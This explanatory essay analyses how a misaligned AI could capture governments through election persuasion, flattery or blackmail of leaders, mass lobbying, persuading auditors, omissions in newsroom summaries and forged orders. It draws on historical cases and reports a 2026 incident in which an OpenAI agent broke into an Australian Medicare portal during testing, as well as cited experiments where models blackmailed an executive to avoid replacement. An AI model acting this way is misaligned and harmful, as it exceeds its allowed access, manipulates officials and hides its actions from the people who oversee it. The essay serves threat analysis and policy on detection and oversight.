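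Poorer campaigns should not have much trouble getting the technology. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues took a small model that anyone can download and added a second model to pick its most persuasive replies. Together, the two models were about as persuasive as an older version of GPT-4o.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues point out that when opposing campaigns both use the best AI systems, the companies that supply them could gain power, because those companies can decide which positions their models will argue for. A misaligned model working for both campaigns could similarly write slightly better arguments for the candidate it preferred. The other campaign would see only that its messages were not working very well.

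### After the votes are counted

A politician who wins with an AI's help can still ignore it. Politicians regularly disappoint the donors and volunteers who got them elected, and an AI that had only supplied arguments would have no more hold on them than a speechwriter has. To control the government, it would need some further power over the winner. It might stay on as an adviser and flatter him, or threaten to reveal something it had found in the large amount of private email a campaign's AI would read. In an experiment Anthropic published in June 2025, models from several companies blackmailed a fictional executive over an affair to avoid being replaced.

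A misaligned AI could also support a candidate who already shared its aims. It would then need less control over the candidate after the election. Such support takes the fewest resources in a party primary or a local race, where few people vote. But the AI would still depend on the candidate not changing his mind.

Candidates who openly offer to let an AI decide have mostly lost badly. *Synthetic political actors* records 179 votes for AI Steve, a British candidacy centred on a chatbot, and 327 for VIC, which ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, with a human as its legal proxy. Team Mirai, a Japanese party that grew out of a campaign for digital democracy, did far better, winning 11 lower-house seats in 2026, but its politicians are people who use AI and can stop using it.

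An AI could lobby legislators without having to win an election. The political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent about 32,000 emails to more than 7,000 American state legislators, some written by students and some by GPT-3, now a very old model. They reported in 2023 that the response rates differed by less than two percentage points. A reply doesn't show that a legislator will vote differently, and staff send many replies without much thought. But a legislator who judges public opinion by the mail he receives could believe that thousands of voters care about an issue when an AI wrote all the letters. An AI could also pay human lobbyists through a company it controlled.

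A misaligned AI might gain more by persuading the people who supervise it than by persuading voters. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues mention that such a system could use persuasion on the humans who audit it. There might be only a dozen auditors, and a dictatorship would have its own, so open politics gives an AI little extra help in persuading them.

### State media in a dictatorship

An AI gains less by changing public opinion in a dictatorship than in a democracy, because opinion in a dictatorship matters mainly when people might revolt or stop cooperating. But whoever controls the state media can reach nearly everyone without competition. *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena et al., 2015) found that radio reduced support for the Nazis while the Weimar government controlled political broadcasts. After Hitler became chancellor and took over the stations, radio increased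 that support. Antisemitic broadcasts worked best where antisemitism had a long history, and backfired where it had been rare.

If an AI wrote the scripts for state television in an authoritarian state, editors and censors would still read them, and editors who fear prison read political news carefully. The broadcasts would probably be more useful to the AI late in a capture than at the beginning. If it already controlled the ruler, it could use them to keep the public calm or the army in line, as coup plotters do when they seize a radio station. An AI can reach the public much more easily in a democracy, but rival broadcasters can contradict it.

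We can also learn only so much about regimes from the experiments, because nearly all the participants lived in democracies and could speak freely. People who have heard one official version of events all their lives might be easier to persuade, or might have learned to distrust any stranger who wants to discuss politics.

### Elections as a repeated test

An AI that gains influence by helping a candidate win has to gain influence over each successor too. From the start of July 2016 to the end of July 2024, Britain had six prime ministers and Russia had one president. Each new prime minister could choose different advisers and cancel contracts. An AI that had spent two years gaining Boris Johnson's trust would have had to start again with Liz Truss, and then again with Rishi Sunak seven weeks later.

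A change of party threatens an AI's influence over a government more than a change of leader does. If two parties are evenly matched and election results are independent, a particular party has a 1 in 16 chance of winning four elections in a row. If an AI had influence over only that party, the other party would probably take power before long and have several years to find and remove the AI. Dictators also lose power, but not on a schedule, and their successors often come from the same inner circle.

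The AI could avoid this test by serving all parties, provided it wanted something they did not fight about. It could ask any government for cheap electricity for data centres or light audits of government software, whereas a request for higher taxes would meet opposition whoever won. The AI industry's own lobbying, which is ordinary and done by identifiable people, prepares for either election result in a similar way. Leading the Future, a political fund that AI investors and executives launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million, has one affiliate that supports Democrats and another that supports Republicans.

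Rivalry between the parties makes it harder for one AI to serve them all. Democratic and Republican campaigns in the United States tend to use different suppliers. For example, most Democrats raise money online through ActBlue, while most Republicans use WinRed. A party that discovered its AI was also advising its opponents would worry about leaks. But rival suppliers may build their products on the same company's model. The parties also might not object to sharing an openly neutral system, just as they don't object to sharing a telephone network.

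The opposition has the strongest motive to reveal that an AI is running the government. That motive disappears if the AI has leverage over the opposition too. An AI in the permanent civil service might not need leverage over any party, as long as no new minister looked closely at what it did.

### What Montesinos paid

In the 1990s Vladimiro Montesinos, the head of Peru's intelligence service, used bribes to gain a hold on both the government and the opposition. McMillan and Zoido write in *How to Subvert Democracy* (2004) that he ran the country in the name of President Alberto Fujimori. Montesinos boasted that Fujimori was "completely malleable". He is about as close as a human has come to the hidden adviser that an AI might be in an elected government. However, Peru was no longer fully democratic. Fujimori had closed Congress in 1992, and although elections resumed, many people believed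 his government rigged the one in 2000.

Montesinos demanded receipts from the people he bribed, had them sign contracts and secretly filmed many of them taking the money. He could use the tapes against anyone who turned on him. They could also have destroyed President Fujimori, so Fujimori could not dismiss him. Sejanus had no such protection when Tiberius turned against him.

The records cover 1998 to 2000 and give an unusually complete list of prices, in US dollars:

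| Who received the bribes | Typical monthly payment | Monthly total |
|---|---|---|
| Senior judges | $5,000 to $10,000 | about $250,000 |
| Politicians | $5,000 to $20,000 | less than $300,000 |
| Owners of the three largest private television channels | $500,000 to $1.5 million | more than $3 million for all channels |

The total for judges is partly a guess, because many of their receipts are missing. The total for politicians is what it cost to obtain a majority in Congress. Fujimori's party had won 51 of the 120 seats and needed ten more votes. Montesinos recruited seventeen opposition members from six parties, twelve to join Fujimori's party and five to stay in their own as informants. He could easily afford the payments, since the intelligence service was receiving $8 million to $9 million a month in 2000, according to Montesinos's bookkeeper.

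Montesinos paid television owners more than he paid politicians or judges, and McMillan and Zoido infer from this that television was the strongest check on the government. They argue that if a politician refused a bribe, he could bribe another, and he could often send a sensitive case to a friendly judge. But he needed every widely watched channel, because any one of them could expose him to the whole country. Each owner could therefore demand a high price, no matter how many others he had already bribed.

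Their other reason is that television helps people act together. Someone who learns privately that the government is corrupt may do nothing, because protesting alone is dangerous. If she sees the evidence on the evening news, she knows that millions of others have seen it too, and that they know the same about her. She can then expect others to protest with her.

The working paper puts this in symbols. Let V(M, J) be the value to Montesinos of his control, where M is 1 if he controls the media and 0 if he does not, and J is the same for the judges. McMillan and Zoido argue that

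V(1, 1) > V(1, 0) > 0, but V(0, 1) = 0.

Controlling the media helped Vladimiro Montesinos, Peru's intelligence chief, even without control of the judges, though controlling both helped him more. Controlling only the judges would have been useless because a free press would have exposed the arrangement. In September 2000, Channel N, a small cable station he had not bribed, repeatedly showed a tape of him paying a congressman, and the government soon fell.

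### Why a bribe may not measure resistance to an AI

Bribe prices partly reflect how rich the recipients were. A few thousand dollars a month, which meant a lot to a judge, would have meant very little to the owner of a television channel. McMillan and Zoido think this explanation is incomplete, since the channels had large debts that reportedly made their owners more willing to sell. Still, because the owners were richer, a bribe a hundred times larger does not show that they were a hundred times more resistant.

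Judges may have been cheap to bribe because their jobs were insecure. By 1997 Fujimori had moved 73 percent of the judiciary into provisional posts, which the government could end. An American federal judge with life tenure would presumably be harder to bribe, so the Peruvian ranking may not apply to other countries.

The list also leaves out anyone who could not be bought. It includes no price for Channel N, the outlet that did Montesinos the most damage. The channel belonged to *El Comercio*, a newspaper that the same family had owned for a century, and the owners seem to have valued its reputation more than money. Montesinos may have tried and failed to buy the channel, or may have thought its audience too small to matter.

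The most important difference is that an AI would not need media owners to cooperate. Montesinos paid owners to suppress things that their journalists knew or could find out. An AI that helped journalists with their research could keep them from discovering such things in the first place, and newsrooms would be paying to use the AI.

Peruvians mostly watched a handful of channels, whereas people today get their news from thousands of sites and accounts, which nobody could bribe one by one. But it is also harder now to get the whole country to watch the same evidence and believe it. The congressman on the tape claimed that the money was a personal loan, and today he could say instead that an AI had made the video.

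### AI in newsrooms

Many journalists already use AI for routine work. In a Reuters Institute survey of 1,004 British journalists, published in 2025, 56 percent said they used it at least once a week. Transcribing interviews was among the most common uses, and that task still leaves journalists to decide what to report.

Some newspapers also publish articles written with AI. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell and colleagues, 2025) used detection software to estimate that AI had written, wholly or in part, about 9 percent of 186,000 articles published by some 1,500 papers in the summer of 2025. The share was higher at small local papers. The researchers read 100 of the flagged articles and found that only five disclosed the use of AI. The 9 percent is a rough figure, because such software makes mistakes and several of the researchers work for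 the company that makes it.

Editors do not always catch errors made by AI tools. In May 2025 the *Chicago Sun-Times* and *The Philadelphia Inquirer* printed a summer reading list from an outside supplier in which most of the books did not exist. In February 2026 the technology site Ars Technica retracted an article containing quotations that an AI tool had invented and attributed to a real person. Outsiders noticed both mistakes within days, because readers could look up the books and the man misquoted knew he had not said those words. A misaligned AI would be harder to catch if it left out facts instead. For example, if a reporter asked it to summarise a 900-page budget, it could omit one contract without writing anything false.

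Money affects how well newsrooms can resist capture. *El Comercio* was in good financial health when it stood up to Montesinos, while the channels that gave in to him were in debt. In a Reuters Institute report of January 2026, news executives expected their traffic from search engines to fall by more than 40 percent within three years, partly because AI now answers readers' questions directly. A newsroom that loses readers this way has more reason to replace reporters with AI, which would leave fewer people to check the AI's output.

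Vladimiro Montesinos, Peru's intelligence chief in the 1990s, had to bribe each large television channel separately. But if most newsrooms used the same model to search documents and decide which leads to follow, they could all miss the same story, much as government offices that share a model can fail together. Reporters with their own sources would be less affected. In a democracy, a payments clerk who notices something odd can still call one of them. In most dictatorships, the clerk would have to find a foreign journalist and could go to prison for talking to one.

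## Noticing and undoing a capture

Undoing a capture starts when someone notices something odd and reports it, as when a payments clerk calls a reporter. Others have to believe the report. Someone with enough authority must then order officials to cut the AI off, and the people who run its computers must obey. Democracies seem better at the early steps, because people can report bad news more safely. A dictator can act faster once he knows about the capture, but he may not find out if the AI controls what he hears.

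### A deer at the Qin court

In 207 BCE Zhao Gao, chief minister to the second emperor of China's Qin dynasty, presented a deer at court and called it a horse. The emperor laughed and asked the people around him what it was. Some said nothing and some agreed with Zhao Gao, who later punished those who had called it a deer. The historian Sima Qian recorded the story roughly a century later, and it may not be true.

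Courtiers around a captured dictator might notice that he changes his mind whenever he consults his AI, or that he promotes people none of them has heard of. But anyone who criticises the AI also criticises the ruler who chose it, and asking colleagues whether they have noticed the same thing could be dangerous.

Officials in a democracy risk less by speaking up, but each may have less evidence that something is wrong. The few people around a dictator see most of his important decisions. In a democracy, officials in one department might know about an unusual contract and those in another about a cancelled audit, and neither would look alarming on its own. Auditors, legislators and journalists can connect these facts if somebody tells them where to look.

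### Chernobyl and SARS

Reactor 4 at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in Soviet Ukraine exploded early on 26 April 1986. For hours the plant's managers reported that the reactor was intact, partly because many of their instruments could not measure such high radiation. A government commission arrived that evening and decided to evacuate Pripyat, the town next to the plant. The next afternoon more than a thousand buses took nearly 50,000 people away within a few hours. The Soviet public heard nothing until the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout and Sweden had asked Moscow about it.

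In 1983, three years before the Chernobyl accident, tests at a similar reactor in Lithuania showed that inserting the control rods, which should shut a reactor down, could briefly increase its power. The designers knew this and promised changes, but Chernobyl's operators did not learn how dangerous the flaw was.

China was slow to admit the outbreak of SARS, a severe lung disease that first appeared in Guangdong province. The earliest known patient fell ill on 16 November 2002. In January 2003, medical experts described the disease in a report to the province, but officials treated the report as top secret. China did not inform the World Health Organization until 11 February. In early April, the health minister said that Beijing had 12 cases. Jiang Yanyong, a retired army surgeon, wrote to two television stations that a single military hospital had 60. Neither station used his letter, but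 *Time* magazine published his account.

On 20 April the government dismissed the health minister and the mayor of Beijing, and raised the city's official count from 37 cases to 339. Workers then built a 1,000-bed hospital in about a week. Like the evacuation of Pripyat, this was impressively fast, but it came after officials had long hidden the problem from the public and often from each other.

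A dictator who found out that an AI had captured one of his ministries might remove it in days. But his officials would have the same reasons to hide the capture as to hide an epidemic, since they would have to explain why they had installed and trusted the AI. This is a more serious problem than the distorted data autocrats normally receive, because the delay gives the AI more time to make itself hard to remove.

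Foreigners were able to help expose both disasters because fallout and viruses cross borders. The capture of a government might produce nothing that foreign instruments could detect. Foreign intelligence services might still notice a ruler behaving strangely, but he would have little reason to believe a warning from his enemies, and they might prefer to exploit the situation.

Democracies hide bad news too. After a fire at Britain's Windscale nuclear site in October 1957, Prime Minister Harold Macmillan withheld the full report of the official inquiry, which the public could not read until 1988. But within days of the fire, the authorities banned the sale of milk from nearby farms, so people knew something was wrong. Chernobyl and SARS are famous because the concealment failed. These cases show that autocracies can delay bad news by days or months, but we can't tell from them how often an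 autocracy hides something for good.

### Who can order the AI off?

If a dictator believes a warning about the AI, he can ban it from every ministry at once. But if the AI has won him over, the people who know about it have no authority to act. A general who disconnected the dictator's AI without permission would look like a plotter, since coups often begin by cutting off the ruler's communications, and he would probably have to carry out a real coup to survive.

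In a democracy, a minister, a legislature or a judge can start undoing a capture without anyone having to overthrow the government first. Courts may take weeks, as they did with DOGE.

In both kinds of regime, officials then have to carry out the order. Officials in a dictatorship have strong reasons to obey quickly and without question, which helps if the order is genuine. The same obedience would help an AI that handled the ruler's messages and sent a second order cancelling the first. Democratic officials are more likely to ask for an explanation. That could expose a false order, but it could also delay a real one, especially if nobody can say how the department will pay pensions without the system.

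### When the ruler dies

A ruler's death ends any influence that depended on his trust. When Saparmurat Niyazov, the dictator of Turkmenistan, died in December 2006, his health minister, Gurbanguly Berdimuhamedow, succeeded him. Berdimuhamedow restored pensions that Niyazov had cut, and later moved a golden statue of Niyazov from the centre of the capital to its outskirts. But the country remained a dictatorship with much the same police and ministries.

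*When Dictators Die* (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, 2016) examined 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2014 and found that the regime remained in place afterwards in 92 percent of cases. A dictator's death would therefore be a poor opportunity to remove an AI that the whole regime relied on.

An adviser who controls a ruler's messages can even gain from the ruler's death. The first Qin emperor died on a journey in 210 BCE, when Zhao Gao was in charge of his seal. According to Sima Qian, Zhao Gao and the chancellor hid the death until they got back to the capital. They forged a letter ordering the emperor's eldest son to kill himself, which he did, and put a younger son on the throne. Zhao Gao had far more power over the new emperor than he'd had over the first. Three years later he forced the second emperor to commit suicide and replaced him with another member of the family, Ziying,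 who had Zhao Gao killed within days.

An AI that could imitate a ruler's voice and writing style could give orders in his name while he lay unconscious, though his doctors and guards would have to keep quiet or believe that he had approved the orders. Officials have hidden a ruler's death for short periods without AI, as North Korea did for two days after Kim Jong Il died in December 2011.

### The president's confidante in South Korea

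South Korea discovered and ended a private adviser's hold over its president in 2016–17. Park Geun-hye had been president since February 2013. Her friend Choi Soon-sil held no public office, but she read and edited Park's speeches and used their friendship to get money from companies.

On 24 October 2016 the broadcaster JTBC reported that it had found a tablet computer containing drafts of 44 of Park's speeches and other statements, which Choi had received before Park delivered them. Park apologised the next day, and prosecutors detained Choi on 31 October. Huge crowds demonstrated every weekend. On 9 December the National Assembly impeached Park by 234 votes to 56, above the 200 it needed, which immediately suspended her powers. The Constitutional Court removed her from office by a vote of 8 to 0 on 10 March 2017, 137 days after the broadcast.

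It could have started much earlier. In November 2014 the newspaper *Segye Ilbo* published a leaked memo from the president's office claiming that Choi's former husband was interfering in government. Park condemned the leak. Prosecutors decided that the claims were baseless and charged the police officer who had written the memo. He reportedly told them that Choi was the most powerful person in the country, her former husband second and Park third. The authorities didn't believe him, so a democracy with a witness inside the president's office and a newspaper willing to print the story still lost almost two years.

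The Constitutional Court faulted Park for hiding Choi's role and denying it when people raised suspicions, which kept parliament and the press from checking her. An AI's influence would be harder to prove. Choi had no right to see drafts of the president's speeches, so finding them on her tablet was strong evidence of wrongdoing. If an AI's official job was to write those speeches, investigators would expect to find thousands of drafts on its servers.

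Choi also left evidence that ordinary people could understand. More than 50 companies had given about 77 billion won to two foundations linked to her, and an aide's phone contained recordings of conversations between him, Park and Choi. Investigators could follow the money and question everyone involved. An AI might leave better records, including every question the president asked and every answer she got. But investigators would have to show that it had slanted its answers towards a goal of its own, which means working out what an honest adviser would have said. Slanting would be very hard to prove if nine in ten of the AI's answers were good advice.

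Removing Park ended Choi's influence, since Choi depended on their friendship and was already in custody. An AI built into the presidential office would have kept working for the prime minister who took over as acting president, and then for whoever won the election in May.

### An OpenAI agent in a Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian government portal with statistics about Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. OpenAI had given the agent a question about public spending on medicine as part of an internal test, and it broke in while looking for the answer. Its developers had not intended it to do so. The *Terms of Reference* for a review of the incident, published by the prime minister's department, describes the agent's activity as "mis-aligned". But the break-in was not an attempt at capture. OpenAI found no sign that the agent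 had kept any access, and nothing suggests that it tried to influence an official.

Most of what outsiders know about the timing comes from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which uses emails and text messages a minister gave to parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. It then found a way to make the Medicare server run instructions it sent through the public page, without an account or password. It read parts of program files and settings, and created a small test file on the server.

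| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June (19 June in Australia) | The agent opens the files | 0 |
| 11 August | OpenAI discovers the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms that the portal has a security flaw | 89 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 93 |
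| 24 September | The government tells the public | 98 |
| 6 October | OpenAI answers questions at a parliamentary hearing | 110 |

The date of discovery comes from TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*; the documents show only that OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August.

OpenAI, not the Australian government, noticed the breach. The company was reviewing old training incidents because its agents had hacked into Hugging Face, an American technology firm, as Pearlman (2026) reports in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. In a 2024 audit, the auditor-general had already found the agency's arrangements for managing significant cyber incidents only "partly effective", according to Information Age's *govt agencies unprepared for significant cyber incident*.

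After discovering the breach, OpenAI waited another 30 days to tell anyone in Australia. It said it had been "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. It then emailed a public inbox for reporting security flaws, and the agency's staff did not see the message for almost 36 hours. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

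The hearing on 6 October made OpenAI explain itself in public, though it did not uncover the breach. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email. This may be the most important thing he said, because it means the government's knowledge of the breach depended on a private company looking for the problem and then choosing to report it.

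Kwon also told the committee that OpenAI had used that inbox because its staff saw the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact technical people. He said the company now monitored models in real time during tests, which had let it report a different hack to the state of New South Wales within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. That is much faster than 84 days, although the 48-hour figure came from the company.

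Six days after Kwon's testimony, the committee advised the prime minister to put independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents (Xinhua, *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies*, 2026). On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of its own review. It plans to introduce a law in 2027 that would make reporting mandatory and create a regulator that can impose penalties, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Until then, AI companies can largely decide for themselves whether to report a breach like this one.

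The Australian government published the review's recommendations but withheld its findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Two weeks later it released almost 100 pages of emails and messages because Senator Fatima Payman had asked for them. They showed that the prime minister's office had learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI's email. The senator could obtain this embarrassing detail without the government's goodwill, which is hard to imagine in a personalist regime.

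According to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), one of the 46 recommendations in the committee's final report would give independent evaluators "employee-like access" to AI companies, and another would stop regulators from using a company's compulsory reports to penalise it. The second addresses the same problem seen with the frightened officials in Guangdong, because a company that expects a fine for every breach it reports has a reason to look less carefully for breaches.

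A real attempt at capture would be harder to find this way. The Medicare agent left records that OpenAI could search months later, but an AI trying to stay hidden might delete or alter its records. OpenAI is also using AI models to help search for similar incidents in about 50 petabytes of data, more than any human staff could read. If one of those models shared the goals of the system it was checking, it could leave out the incriminating records.

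### Why silence elsewhere proves little

Information Age reports that by October 2026 OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations around the world about incidents involving its misaligned agents. Authoritarian governments do not appear to have announced any comparable breach of their own systems. There may have been none, or a government may have failed to notice a breach, as Australia did, or noticed it and kept it secret. An American company might hesitate to tell a hostile government about a security flaw, and that government might not believe the breach was an accident.

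Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that an AI agent has broken into a particular government's computers. If the government would announce such a breach 60 percent of the time, its silence lowers that chance to

0.5 × 0.4 ÷ (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5) = 0.29, or 29 percent.

If a government would announce a breach only 5 percent of the time, its silence lowers the chance that it has been breached from 50 percent to just 49 percent. These percentages are invented, but they show why outsiders learn much less from silence in Beijing or Moscow than from silence in Canberra.

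Rulers may also know about incidents that they don't make public. Since November 2025, Chinese rules have required operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents to the authorities within an hour. If operators obey, Chinese leaders could hear about a detected intrusion much sooner than Australia's prime minister heard about his. The rules don't help if nobody detects the intrusion, and an operator who expects punishment may classify a serious incident as minor to avoid reporting it. Outsiders have almost no way to check for unpublished incidents, so a count of published ones would make Australia look less safe than a country that had the same breach and kept it secret.
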